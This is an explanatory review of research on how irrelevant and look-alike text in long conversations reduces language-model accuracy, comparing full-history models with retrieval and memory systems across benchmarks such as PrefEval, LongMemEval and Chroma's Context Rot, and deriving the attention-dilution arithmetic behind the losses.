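# Distractor text in long inputs: why language models can lose accuracy where retrieval and memory systems stay stable

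## Long dialogues, distractor text and two ways of answering from them

Language models answer questions about a past conversation using whatever text the surrounding software puts in their input. This can be the whole conversation or a small selection from it, and the choice matters most when most of the conversation is irrelevant to the question. Suppose a user tells a chatbot early on that they have been vegan for years. Several hundred turns follow about a spreadsheet, a cover letter and a noisy boiler. Then the user asks for a restaurant in Lisbon on Friday night. A generic answer would list seafood places, which would be wrong because the user said they were vegan hundreds of turns earlier.

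In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called PrefEval from cases like this. They paired each preference with a later request that a generic reply would probably get wrong, and filled the space between with unrelated turns from a collection of a million real chats. Ten turns of filler came to about 3,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads, often words or parts of words), and 300 turns came to about 103,000.

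A standalone model, meaning one with no search or memory component, receives the whole dialogue, including the sentence about being vegan, the boiler, the cover letter and the final question. This works only while the dialogue fits in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model accepts in one call, usually counting its answer. *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over large document collections, gives 128,000 tokens as the upper limit for most base models. A dialogue of 103,000 tokens fits in a window of that size. Three of the models in the benchmark accepted a million tokens. Inputs of four and ten million tokens exceeded the models' limits, so for those the benchmark relied on systems with a retrieval or memory component.

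Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step that compares the restaurant question with the stored turns and selects a few, and the model answers from those alone. Five turns of average PrefEval length would come to about 1,700 tokens, whether the full dialogue has thirty turns or three hundred. A memory system extracts facts from past dialogue, stores them as entries such as "user is vegan", and later passes the relevant entries to the model. If the selection works, neither method passes the text about the boiler to the model.

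It may not work even in the restaurant case, which is easy because the user stated a food preference outright and then asked about food. A search that ranks turns by similarity to the question could still rank an old exchange about flights to Lisbon above the stated preference. The search is harder when the user never states the preference and only turns down every steakhouse the chatbot suggests, a form that PrefEval also includes. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) reports its largest gains over existing memory systems on implicit preferences in long inputs, where "semantic similarity fundamentally fails". In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to tests that bury one finished statement in unrelated chat. They argue that people reveal preferences gradually, over many errands, and that such tests reduce the task to a search for a sentence. They seem right that the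 design is unrealistic, but it has an advantage for measuring the effect of added text, because the experimenter knows exactly which sentence the answer needs.

### Evidence, distractor text and attention

That sentence is the evidence, the part of the input that a system needs to answer the question. The rest is distractor text, which can be off-topic or look-alike. Off-topic text, such as the text about the boiler, is unrelated to the question. Look-alike text resembles the evidence but doesn't answer the question. It would include a mention by the user of a sister who was vegan until last year and now loves oysters. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report on 18 models, the evidence is a tip from a college classmate to write every week, and one look-alike is a tip from a college professor to write every day. Only look-alike text gives the model a plausible wrong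 answer to copy. Papers use the word "distractor" differently, and Chroma reserves it for look-alikes, so figures for "distractors" from two papers may describe quite different inputs.

The vegan sentence can influence a reply 103,000 tokens later through attention, the operation that moves information between tokens inside the model. For each token it processes, the model scores the tokens available to it, turns the scores into weights, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. It repeats this many times, in parallel and in successive layers. Attention gives every token a path to every other, as Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, but the model may still not use the evidence. A function called softmax makes the weights add up to one, so each added turn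 about the boiler takes some share of the total, however small. The evidence needs a large enough share to change which restaurants the model names.

### Early experiments

Two papers from 2023 set the terms of the subject, both using models that developers have since replaced. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added one irrelevant sentence to each, such as somebody's shoe size. When OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote out its reasoning step by step, its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4%. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used longer inputs of up to 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly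 one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the right passage came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it came tenth, which is worse than the 56.1% it scored with no passages at all. A search engine had picked the other passages, which resembled the right one. Replacing them with random passages raised accuracy, but the models still had trouble using the whole input.

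Later models are also sensitive to irrelevant sentences. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found this sensitivity in a more tightly controlled arithmetic test, and found that training on problems with strong distractors reduced it. Results on the position of the evidence are more mixed. Chroma tried eleven positions and saw no notable difference on its own task, while *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) still treats the middle of the input as a problem to fix. The effect of position probably depends on the task as well as the model.

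### What needle tests measure

The usual test for long inputs, the needle-in-a-haystack test, also dates from 2023. The experimenter inserts one fact, the needle, into a long stretch of unrelated text, the haystack, and asks the model for it. A common needle, reproduced in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" and then mentions a sandwich in Dolores Park. The question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) points out that the original haystacks consist of irrelevant documents that a model could hardly confuse with the needle. A model can therefore get a perfect score by finding the one place in the input that repeats the question's words.

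The restaurant question gives no such help, since "vegan" and "somewhere to eat in Lisbon" have no words in common. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, built a needle test with this property. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Another pair requires knowing that vegans do not eat fish. In one comparison at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 98.5% on questions directly about what the needle stated, 56.2% on a set of questions without shared words, and 25.9% on another such set that needed a longer chain of association.

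Chroma reasonably objects that 72.4% of these pairs require outside knowledge, such as where the Kiasma museum is, so a wrong answer may reflect a gap in knowledge. Chroma's own experiment avoids most of this problem. For each question, Chroma wrote eight needles, ranging from close paraphrases to loosely related text, and kept each pair fixed while the haystack grew. The better models handled even the loosely related needles in short inputs, but accuracy on those needles fell faster than on the close ones as the input grew. So the models could make the connection, but the added text interfered.

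Scores on the two sorts of test can differ widely. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reports that at 32,000 tokens the small model Qwen3-4B, with one adjustment to how it encodes position, scored 88.0% on a conventional needle task and 4.6% on the test by Modarressi and colleagues. It scored only 32.2% on that test at 4,000 tokens, so length explains only part of the difference.

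Needle scores also stop being informative early. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* tracked a model through further training on long texts and describes its needle score as showing "deceptive saturation". A finer measure, the probability the model gave to the words of the correct answer, kept improving until 150 billion tokens of training. A near-perfect needle score shows little more than that a model can locate text resembling the question.

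### Accuracy as a curve

A better way to measure robustness to distractor text is to keep each question, its evidence and its correct answer fixed while adding distractor text until every input is N tokens long. A(N) is the share of questions that the system answers correctly at that length, and robustness is the shape of this curve as N grows. Ghaffari and colleagues start the curve at a short reference length N₀ and write the loss as P(N) = A(N₀) − A(N). Fixed questions are essential because in some long-input benchmarks the task itself grows with the input. Chroma gives the example of a search through an ever larger graph, where a fall in accuracy could come from the length or from the harder search.

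Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, measured such curves for two OpenAI models on two sets of 200 questions. The SQuAD questions can be answered from one short span of text, while the HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages. Each input contained the same window of up to 256 tokens with the answer in it. Dhara and Sheth put unrelated chunks before this window, leaving out any that happened to contain the answer.

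| Input length | HotpotQA, gpt-4.1 | HotpotQA, gpt-4.1-mini | SQuAD, gpt-4.1 | SQuAD, gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 0.575 | 0.505 | 0.635 | 0.545 |
| 512 tokens | 0.405 | 0.320 | 0.590 | 0.545 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.330 | 0.260 | 0.595 | 0.555 |
| 2,048 tokens | 0.305 | 0.260 | 0.570 | 0.520 |

With the same models and the same amount of added text, accuracy falls steeply on HotpotQA but barely changes on SQuAD. Robustness therefore depends on the task as well as the model. The longest input here is only about as long as six turns of PrefEval chat, so the table doesn't show how the models would perform in a dialogue of several hundred turns. Also, a 256-token window may not hold every passage needed to answer a HotpotQA question, so some of those questions may have lacked part of their evidence even before distractor text was added.

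The SQuAD columns also separate two properties that are easy to run together. Stability means a flat curve, and accuracy means a high one. The smaller model lost 0.025 between the shortest and longest inputs and the larger model 0.065, yet the larger model was more accurate at every length. Anyone choosing by stability would pick the model that gives more wrong answers. (The two losses differ by only eight questions out of 200, which is thin ground for ranking the models on stability in any case.)

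Accuracy can also stay flat because it is already too low to fall much further. On PrefEval's restaurant questions, without any reminder to consider the user's preferences, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the preference in 7% of cases after 10 turns and in 9% after 300. It looks stable if those are the only two points compared. Any report of a small loss therefore needs to include the starting accuracy and to start from a length short enough that accuracy has not already dropped.

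The accuracy of retrieval and memory systems stays stable as the dialogue grows, largely because the model's input stays about the same size, although the search step has more to sort through. The level of accuracy depends heavily on recall, the share of the needed evidence that the search step finds. In the account by Ghaffari and colleagues, a filter replaces N competing distractors with a much smaller number K, but sometimes drops needed evidence.

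Recent measurements are mixed. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models in 100-turn dialogues. With the accumulated history as input, accuracy was about 0.6 over the first five turns and about 0.1 after turn 20. In dialogues whose questions never became harder, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.82 to 0.86 with a verified summary of the current state, against 0.10 to 0.14 with the history. An ordinary memory system might do less well than the verified summary, because its stored facts are not guaranteed to be right.

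*BioMem* (2026) found the reverse. On 325 questions about long medical conversations, a model with the complete history beat all four memory-based methods. One of those methods, A-MEM, answered 5% of questions correctly when it retrieved none of the needed memories, 57% when it retrieved some and 89% when it retrieved all of them. Those three groups contain different questions, so the figures do not prove that better recall alone would have closed the gap.

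## What off-topic turns do to a model's accuracy

The measured loss of accuracy from unrelated chat varies widely, even for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 26 percentage points on one test of long dialogues, 6 on another and none in a third experiment. The three experiments differed in what the model had to do with the evidence, how directly the dialogue stated it, and whether some of the added text resembled it. These differences seem to matter at least as much as the number of added tokens.

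### Following a preference after unrelated chat

Accuracy fell most steeply on PrefEval. Zhao and colleagues put the user's preference in the first turn and the request in the last, and counted a reply as correct only if it respected the preference and helped the user. With no further prompting, accuracy averaged over 20 topics fell from about 80% to below 30% when five unrelated turns separated the preference from the request. It came close to zero for every model in that comparison somewhere between 30 and 300 turns. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results apply to that generation.

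Five turns take up very little of a context window, so the models could probably still find the preference. A variant of the experiment supports this. Just before the model answered, the experimenters reminded it to consider the user's earlier preferences but did not repeat them, so it still had to find the right one. The results for restaurant requests were as follows.

| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
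|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After 10 turns, Gemini could find the preference nearly every time but rarely acted on it without a reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, so the added text had probably done more than make the preference seem irrelevant. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 98% at both lengths with the reminder, but 14% at the longer length without it. Zhao and colleagues caution that o1-preview may use more computation per answer than the other models, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, its score shows that even a 2024 model could use the preference after 103,000 tokens of chat when reminded.

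An easier version of the test offered four replies, one of which fitted the preference, so guessing would score 25%. Claude 3 Sonnet chose correctly in 95% of cases with almost no filler and in 53% at 84,000 tokens. Asking it to criticise and revise its first choice lowered its accuracy further, to 37%. When models failed to recall the preference, their revisions tended to include a made-up one and switch to another option at random.

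Retrieval worked best for most models, but accuracy still fell as the dialogue grew. Given only the five exchanges most similar to the request, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 98% when the dialogue was 1,000 tokens long and 78% when it was 103,000. The model's input hardly grew, so the search probably returned the wrong exchanges more often. Given the full dialogue and a reminder instead, the model scored 74% at the longer length, only four points lower than with retrieval.

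Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task, also recovered much of the loss. Zhao and colleagues trained the small model Mistral-7B on four fifths of the topics and tested it on the rest. The training replies came from the same model answering with a reminder, so in effect it learned to answer as if it had been reminded. It then outperformed retrieval without a reminder. Training on dialogues with up to 10 unrelated turns carried over to dialogues of 70 turns much better than training with fewer. Seventy turns is still far short of 300, but the result suggests that a good part of the loss on PrefEval comes from learned behavior that training can change.

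Some added text helped. When the user also stated preferences on other subjects, models followed the first one more often. Contradictory preferences helped even more, though the experimenters always placed the tested preference after the one it contradicted. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that stating several preferences leads the model to treat them all as constraints on its answer. This would fit the effect of the reminder, which also makes it more obvious that preferences matter to the reply.

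### The evidence alone against the full history

PrefEval tests both whether a model can find a preference and whether it will use it. A direct question about the past removes most of the second difficulty. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 such questions about a user's earlier chats with an assistant. They hid the evidence in passing remarks, such as a user mentioning a newly bought car while asking for help with insurance. Around the sessions containing the evidence, they placed unrelated sessions chosen not to conflict with it. Some came from public chat collections, and others were simulated chats about other aspects of the user's life. The standard history is about 115,000 tokens long.

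Each model answered once from the evidence sessions alone and once from the full history. GPT-4o fell from 87.0% to 60.6%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 74.4% to 33.4%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was slightly worse than its larger sibling on the evidence alone but 12 points better on the full history, so skill at answering from short inputs was a poor guide to skill with long ones. Making the models take notes on the material before answering raised GPT-4o's score in both conditions and left the gap about as wide as before. (Wu and colleagues describe the losses as 30% to 60%, but these are shares of the starting accuracy. GPT-4o's 30% is a loss of 26 percentage points.)

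Newer models lose less accuracy on the same test. In *ContextFact* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 92.6% with only the evidence sessions and 83.2% with the full history. That loss of about 9 points is much smaller than the 26 points Wu and colleagues found, though the two are only roughly comparable because the prompts and grading model differ. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) reports 89.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the full history. It gives no score for the evidence alone, but the loss can be at most 10.8 points, even if the model would have scored 100% there.

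The results for Qwen3.5-27B also show where the remaining loss lies. With the full history it answered 47 fewer questions correctly out of 500. Of these, 43 came from three types of question:

- On questions that combine facts from several sessions, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 75.2%.
- On questions about dates and intervals, it fell from 91.7% to 77.4%.
- On questions that require a suggestion suited to the user's tastes, it fell from 90% to 70%, though there were only 30 of these.

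Recall of a single fact the user had mentioned barely changed, at 97.1% against 94.3%. The same holds on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two people. The full dialogue is only about 20,000 tokens, and much of the added text concerns the same people and events. Qwen3.5-27B lost 1 point on single facts and 17 on questions about time. This model had trouble when it needed several pieces of evidence and missing any one of them could make the answer wrong. Indirect wording of a single fact caused it little difficulty.

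*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with seven models. All but one of its authors work for the company behind MemOS, a commercial memory system, so they have some interest in showing that standalone models struggle. The paper's 2,006 questions concern facts that a user states, corrects or asks the assistant to forget. The evidence alone averages about 2,600 tokens, and the long version scatters it through about 61,000 tokens of chat.

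| Source | Model | Evidence alone | Full history | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 87.0% | 60.6% | −26.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 33.4% | −41.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 45.4% | −25.6 |
| *ContextFact* | Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6% | 83.2% | −9.4 |
| Hao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 79.0% | −12.6 |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 91.4% | 79.0% | −12.4 |
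| Hao and colleagues | GLM-4.6 | 88.8% | 80.8% | −8.0 |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.9% | 79.8% | −8.1 |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 85.0% | 79.4% | −5.6 |
| Hao and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.8% | 66.3% | −18.5 |
| Hao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.0% | 79.8% | +0.8 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven, lost less accuracy than every other model except DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so newer models are not always more stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B clearly led when given only the evidence, but their lead disappeared on the full history, where six of the seven models scored between 79.0% and 80.8%. In some models, accuracy fell most on questions with several parts, as it did for Qwen3.5-27B on LongMemEval. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, lost about 10 points on facts stated once and 16 on questions about a whole sequence of changes.

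DeepSeek's tiny gain is probably at least partly noise. Hao and colleagues point to instability in the model that graded the answers. They also suggest that the short version led DeepSeek to repeat old values because they appeared close to the new ones.

These losses reflect the combined effect of off-topic chat and text that resembled the evidence. Hao and colleagues inserted an average of 5.7 of these similar snippets per dialogue, none of which changed the facts. They did not test the unrelated chat alone, so we can't tell from this test how much of the loss each kind of text caused.

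### Chroma's experiments

Chroma did try to separate these influences. The company sells retrieval software, so it benefits if customers conclude that long inputs are unreliable, but it published the code for repeating its tests. It tested 18 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen families at eight input lengths, up to each model's maximum. Most results appear only as charts that group models together, so the direction of an effect is easier to report than its size. The models were current in July 2025, and developers have since released several generations of successors.

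In the experiment with close and loosely related evidence, Chroma measured how closely the evidence resembled the question by cosine similarity, a number computed from numerical representations of two texts that is higher when their meanings are closer. For the question about a classmate's writing advice, the eight versions of the evidence scored from 0.445 to 0.775. Chroma first checked that the surrounding essays contained no other answer. Accuracy fell faster for the less similar half, so added text probably reduces accuracy more when the answer depends on an offhand remark about insurance in a dialogue than when it appears in a sentence that nearly repeats the question.

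For the experiment on look-alikes, Chroma chose evidence that models normally found easily, then added either one or four sentences that came close to answering the question. The four were the professor's tip, the worst advice from a classmate, advice from a classmate in high school, and advice that the writer no longer thought was the best. One lowered accuracy, all four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Some were more harmful than others, and in one combination of evidence and filler, two of the four accounted for most of the wrong answers. A careful reader could rule out all four, so choosing one is a mistake and not a reasonable guess.

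Chroma also varied the filler, placing evidence about writing, and separately evidence about search technology, into essays by the investor Paul Graham and into scientific papers. Models did better with out-of-place evidence in the essays, but whether the evidence fit made almost no difference in the papers. Chroma rightly declines to generalise from two topics.

The order of the filler sentences had a more consistent and more surprising effect. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences than when it left them in their original order. Chroma has no explanation for this result, since one might expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. The result suggests that tests with scrambled filler may underestimate how much accuracy models lose in real conversation, where neighbouring sentences usually belong together.

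For its last relevant test, Chroma selected 306 questions from LongMemEval and compared full prompts of about 113,000 tokens with trimmed ones of about 300. Every model did better on the short prompts. Letting models reason before answering raised scores on both, but a gap remained. The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they more often said they could not determine the answer.

Two choices probably make this gap larger than off-topic turns alone would. Chroma cut away the rest of the evidence sessions as well as the unrelated ones, whereas Wu and colleagues kept the evidence sessions whole. It also left out simple recall of single facts, on which Qwen3.5-27B lost almost nothing, and kept the questions about time and about several sessions, on which it lost most. (It kept questions about updated facts too, where the loss was small.)

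The first of these choices can also matter for recent models. In *PRAGMA* (2026), a test of personal advice based on past conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.00 for alignment with the user's history when it read the original evidence sessions and 90.75 when it read a summary of the evidence. Neither input contained unrelated sessions. But the summary may already include some of the interpretation the model would otherwise have to do, so the difference may not be due only to the extra words in the original sessions.

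### A long chat with almost no loss

One experiment found almost no effect of distractor text. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) told each model at the start of a chat to remember 12 facts and rules, such as a project's codename. Each later turn contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or confusing text and a request to summarise the session or answer a question about the 12 facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right at around turn 140, shortly before the experimenters stopped for lack of time. A DeepSeek model had all 12 right at turn 200.

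The task explains much of this, because the model only had to restate facts already identified as important, and its own summaries kept repeating them. By turn 140 the input would have contained many copies of the codename, some of them very recent. In LongMemEval the evidence typically appears once, in a remark about something else, with no indication that anyone will ask about it. Ma and Liu acknowledge that their test involved little reasoning and that the facts were present throughout.

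The repetition also weakens the result as a test of long inputs. Ma and Liu allowed for about 500 tokens per turn, but 400 to 800 English words usually come to about 530 to 1,070 tokens, so the dialogue may have come closer to the context window's limit than they intended. Even if the first turn had dropped out of the window, the later summaries would have supplied the facts. The experiment still shows that irrelevant text does not erase facts that the dialogue keeps repeating, which is useful in practice because software can arrange for such repetition.

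Whether a model should keep an earlier fact depends on the task. When the user proposed changing the project's name, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification, which Ma and Liu count as resistance to false information. But on a LongMemEval question about updated facts, keeping the old value would be an error.

Models can fail to apply what a user has said even without any distraction. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months of chat, averaging about 163,000 tokens, in which a life event changes what the user wants. The user mentions the event but not the new preference. For instance, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. The model then has to pick the most suitable of five replies.

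On 200 of these questions, Li and colleagues compared the full history with the relevant conversations alone, which had a median length of 5,300 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and 27.0% with the relevant conversations alone, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and 58.0%. Removing nearly all the distractor text helped neither model. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, so the difficulty was in inferring the new preference from the event.

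GPT-6 Astra scored too close to the 20% expected from guessing to show much about stability, but Gemini 4 Argon scored far enough above that level for a drop to be visible, and its accuracy did not fall. PrefEval and HorizonBench both test preferences, but shortening the dialogue helps greatly on one and not at all on the other.

### Off-topic and look-alike text at equal length

In most of these experiments, a longer input is also more likely to contain a sentence that resembles the evidence. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) kept the length constant and changed only the filler. The evidence was a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence with the code. With neutral filler, such as random words or numbers, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 96% to 100% of cases at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With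 filler made of other sentences about secret codes, it was right in 11% to 21% of cases.

Part of the accuracy loss came from asking an unanswerable question. The filler assigned codes to nouns drawn at random from a list of 51, so long inputs also gave the river dozens of other codes, and nothing in the text marked one of them as correct. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens that happened to contain no other code for the same noun, five models scored 97% to 100%, despite all the other sentences in the same format.

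Ghaffari and colleagues found the same boundary. Accuracy stayed at 100% even with a hundred distractor sentences that used a different label, such as "backup code". It fell close to zero when the distractors were identical to the evidence except for the number, and a single such sentence among fifty distractors lowered it by about a third. Here too the model had little or no basis for choosing between the numbers.

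The robust finding from these two results is that even small models lose almost no accuracy to large amounts of unrelated filler when the question repeats the wording of the evidence. Chroma's experiment is better evidence about look-alike sentences, because its look-alikes differ from the right sentence in ways that a reader can use to tell them apart.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) extends the point to models that reason before answering. It grouped questions by how similar they were to the added distractors, which included random documents, random chat history and deliberately confusing passages. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the models seem to have reasoned more because they treated similar text as useful information.

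This affects how well the test results apply to real conversations. A user who talks to one assistant for months will mention several trips to Lisbon, more than one diet and a number of restaurants. Turns about the boiler would usually remain harmless to a question about dinner, but much of what accumulates would not be off-topic in this sense. PrefEval's random chats from strangers contain less of this material than one person's history would, and even LongMemEval excludes conflicting details by design.

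## How distractor text competes for attention

In the secret-code experiments, even small models handled large amounts of unrelated filler but failed when a few sentences resembled the evidence. Much of this difference follows from how attention weights are calculated. The same calculation implies that enough unrelated text can also draw attention away from the evidence.

### From scores to shares

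A model runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel. When it is about to name a restaurant, each head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current token, and a list of the same length called a key from each token it can attend to. A token's score is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by the square root of that length. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives each token's share of the attention.

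Suppose one head gives "vegan" a score of 4, "oysters" (from the remark about the sister) a score of 2, and "boiler" a score of 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the shares of attention are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding fifty more tokens about the boiler, each with a score of 0, lowers the share of "vegan" to 0.48 without changing any earlier score.

The general case takes only a little more algebra. Let the evidence have Tg tokens, each with score s, and let the distractor text have Td tokens, of which a fraction p is look-alike. Off-topic tokens score De below the evidence, and look-alike tokens score Dh below it. The exponentials then add up to

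- Tg·exp(s) for the evidence,
- (1 − p)·Td·exp(s − De) for the off-topic text,
- p·Td·exp(s − Dh) for the look-alike text.

Dividing the evidence's part by the total and cancelling Tg·exp(s) gives

share of the evidence = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb),

with a = (Td/Tg)·exp(−De) and b = (Td/Tg)·exp(−Dh).

Suppose a dialogue contains a thousand times as much distractor text as evidence, and the evidence's attention score is 6 higher than that of off-topic text and 2 higher than that of look-alike text. If all the distractor text is off-topic, the evidence receives 0.29 of the attention. Doubling the off-topic text lowers this to 0.17. Replacing a tenth of the original distractor text with look-alikes lowers it to 0.06, even though the input is no longer than before. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so a look-alike token, which scores 4 higher than an off-topic one, receives about 55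 times as much attention.

When the off-topic text doubles, the evidence can keep its share of attention if its score lead over that text grows by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a rule for one relevant token among N. To receive half of the attention, the token needs a score about ln N above the others, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that if m distractor tokens score within Δ of a single evidence token, the evidence token's share is at most 1/(1 + m·exp(−Δ)). Its share therefore shrinks towards zero as the input grows, if a constant proportion of the tokens stays within a fixed gap of its score.

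Bansal and colleagues also planted a bug in a code repository and gave small Qwen3 models between 5 and 10,000 lines of the surrounding code. Accuracy fell sharply as the amount of code grew. But finding a bug requires ruling out every other line, so the task itself gets harder with length. Dilution of attention may therefore explain only part of the drop.

Some attention may also go to tokens that aren't useful. Many heads give a large weight to a fixed token, often the first, whatever it contains, which researchers call an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that a sink taking half of the total attention hurts more at a million tokens than at four thousand. In the example above, it would halve the evidence's share in every case, from 0.29 to 0.14 and from 0.06 to 0.03. The loss matters most where the share was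 already close to the minimum the model needs.

### The first tenth of look-alike text

In the worked example, replacing a tenth of the off-topic text with look-alikes lowers the evidence's share of attention by 0.23, and replacing the rest lowers it by only another 0.05 because the share is already small by then. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang looked for this pattern in the accuracy of four models with 1 to 80 billion parameters.

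Each input contained a passage with the answer and enough other passages, of 100 to 150 tokens each, to total between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The look-alikes were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had found for the question, excluding any in which GPT-4o mini detected the answer. The off-topic text was either random Wikipedia passages or a few short, repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. Gao and colleagues shuffled the passages and varied the proportion of look-alikes while keeping the length constant. They used 200 questions per setting, from four question sets. The accuracies below are for one of these sets, Natural Questions, at 128,000 tokens with the repeated filler.

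| Model | No look-alikes | 1% | 10% | 100% | Part of the loss in the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

The first tenth of the look-alikes caused at least half of the loss in all four models, compared with the 10% expected if every look-alike did equal harm. The pattern was weaker in some other settings. On the PopQA dataset, the largest model lost 18 points in total, only 4 of them in the first tenth. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing on Natural Questions in the first tenth.

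The title also makes the amount sound smaller than it is. At 128,000 tokens, a tenth of the input is about a hundred passages. Ten look-alike passages, or 1%, cost Llama-3.1-8B only 1.5 points, which is within the noise for 200 questions. (They cost the 1B model 20 points.)

The results without look-alikes show the effect of off-topic text alone. With the repeated filler, Qwen3-Next-80B was as accurate at 128,000 tokens as at 4,000, even on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. With random Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points on Natural Questions and by 16 points on HotpotQA, from 85.0% to 69.0%. So unrelated prose can reduce accuracy considerably when a question needs several facts, and tests that use repetitive filler don't detect this effect.

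Gao and colleagues then measured the attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B. They used only the 1% to 2% of heads that respond most strongly to the passage with the answer, since other heads do unrelated work. The gap was about 7 to 10 for the repeated filler and 2 to 3 for look-alikes. The two gaps differed by 5.83 on average, so one look-alike token counts as much as 340 tokens of filler. When a tenth of the passages are look-alikes, they account for about 97% of the competition. The difference was largest, at 8.0, when only 1% of the passages were look-alikes, and it shrank to 4.1 at 90%, which makes the early loss even steeper.

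Their published formula has the same form as the one above but leaves out the division by Tg. This doesn't change the form of the argument, but it greatly exaggerates the dilution. With 128,000 distractor tokens, 125 evidence tokens and a gap of 8.5, the evidence receives 0.83 of the attention when all the distractors are filler, compared with 0.04 without the division. With a look-alike gap of 2.5, the corrected share falls to 0.10 when a tenth of the distractor text is look-alike and to 0.01 when all of it is. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 62% of questions correctly in that last condition. Either a small share of attention is often sufficient, or the average scores understate how strongly the model picks out the few tokens that contain the answer.

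Sharpening the softmax, a natural remedy, lowered accuracy at every proportion of look-alikes when Gao and colleagues tried it in Llama-3.1-8B. They divided all scores by a temperature of 0.9, which widens the gaps between them. They attribute the drop to the rest of the model having been trained with a temperature of 1.

Filtering worked better, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly by making the input shorter. In one run, they started with 80% look-alikes and removed only those. In another, they started with 20% look-alikes and removed only random passages. Both runs shortened the input from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by about the same amount in both, although the first run had removed four fifths of its look-alikes and the second none. Removing look-alikes had a clear advantage only below that length, as their number approached zero. When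 the researchers shortened the input while keeping the proportion of look-alikes at 20%, 50% or 80%, accuracy at each length was nearly the same for all three proportions.

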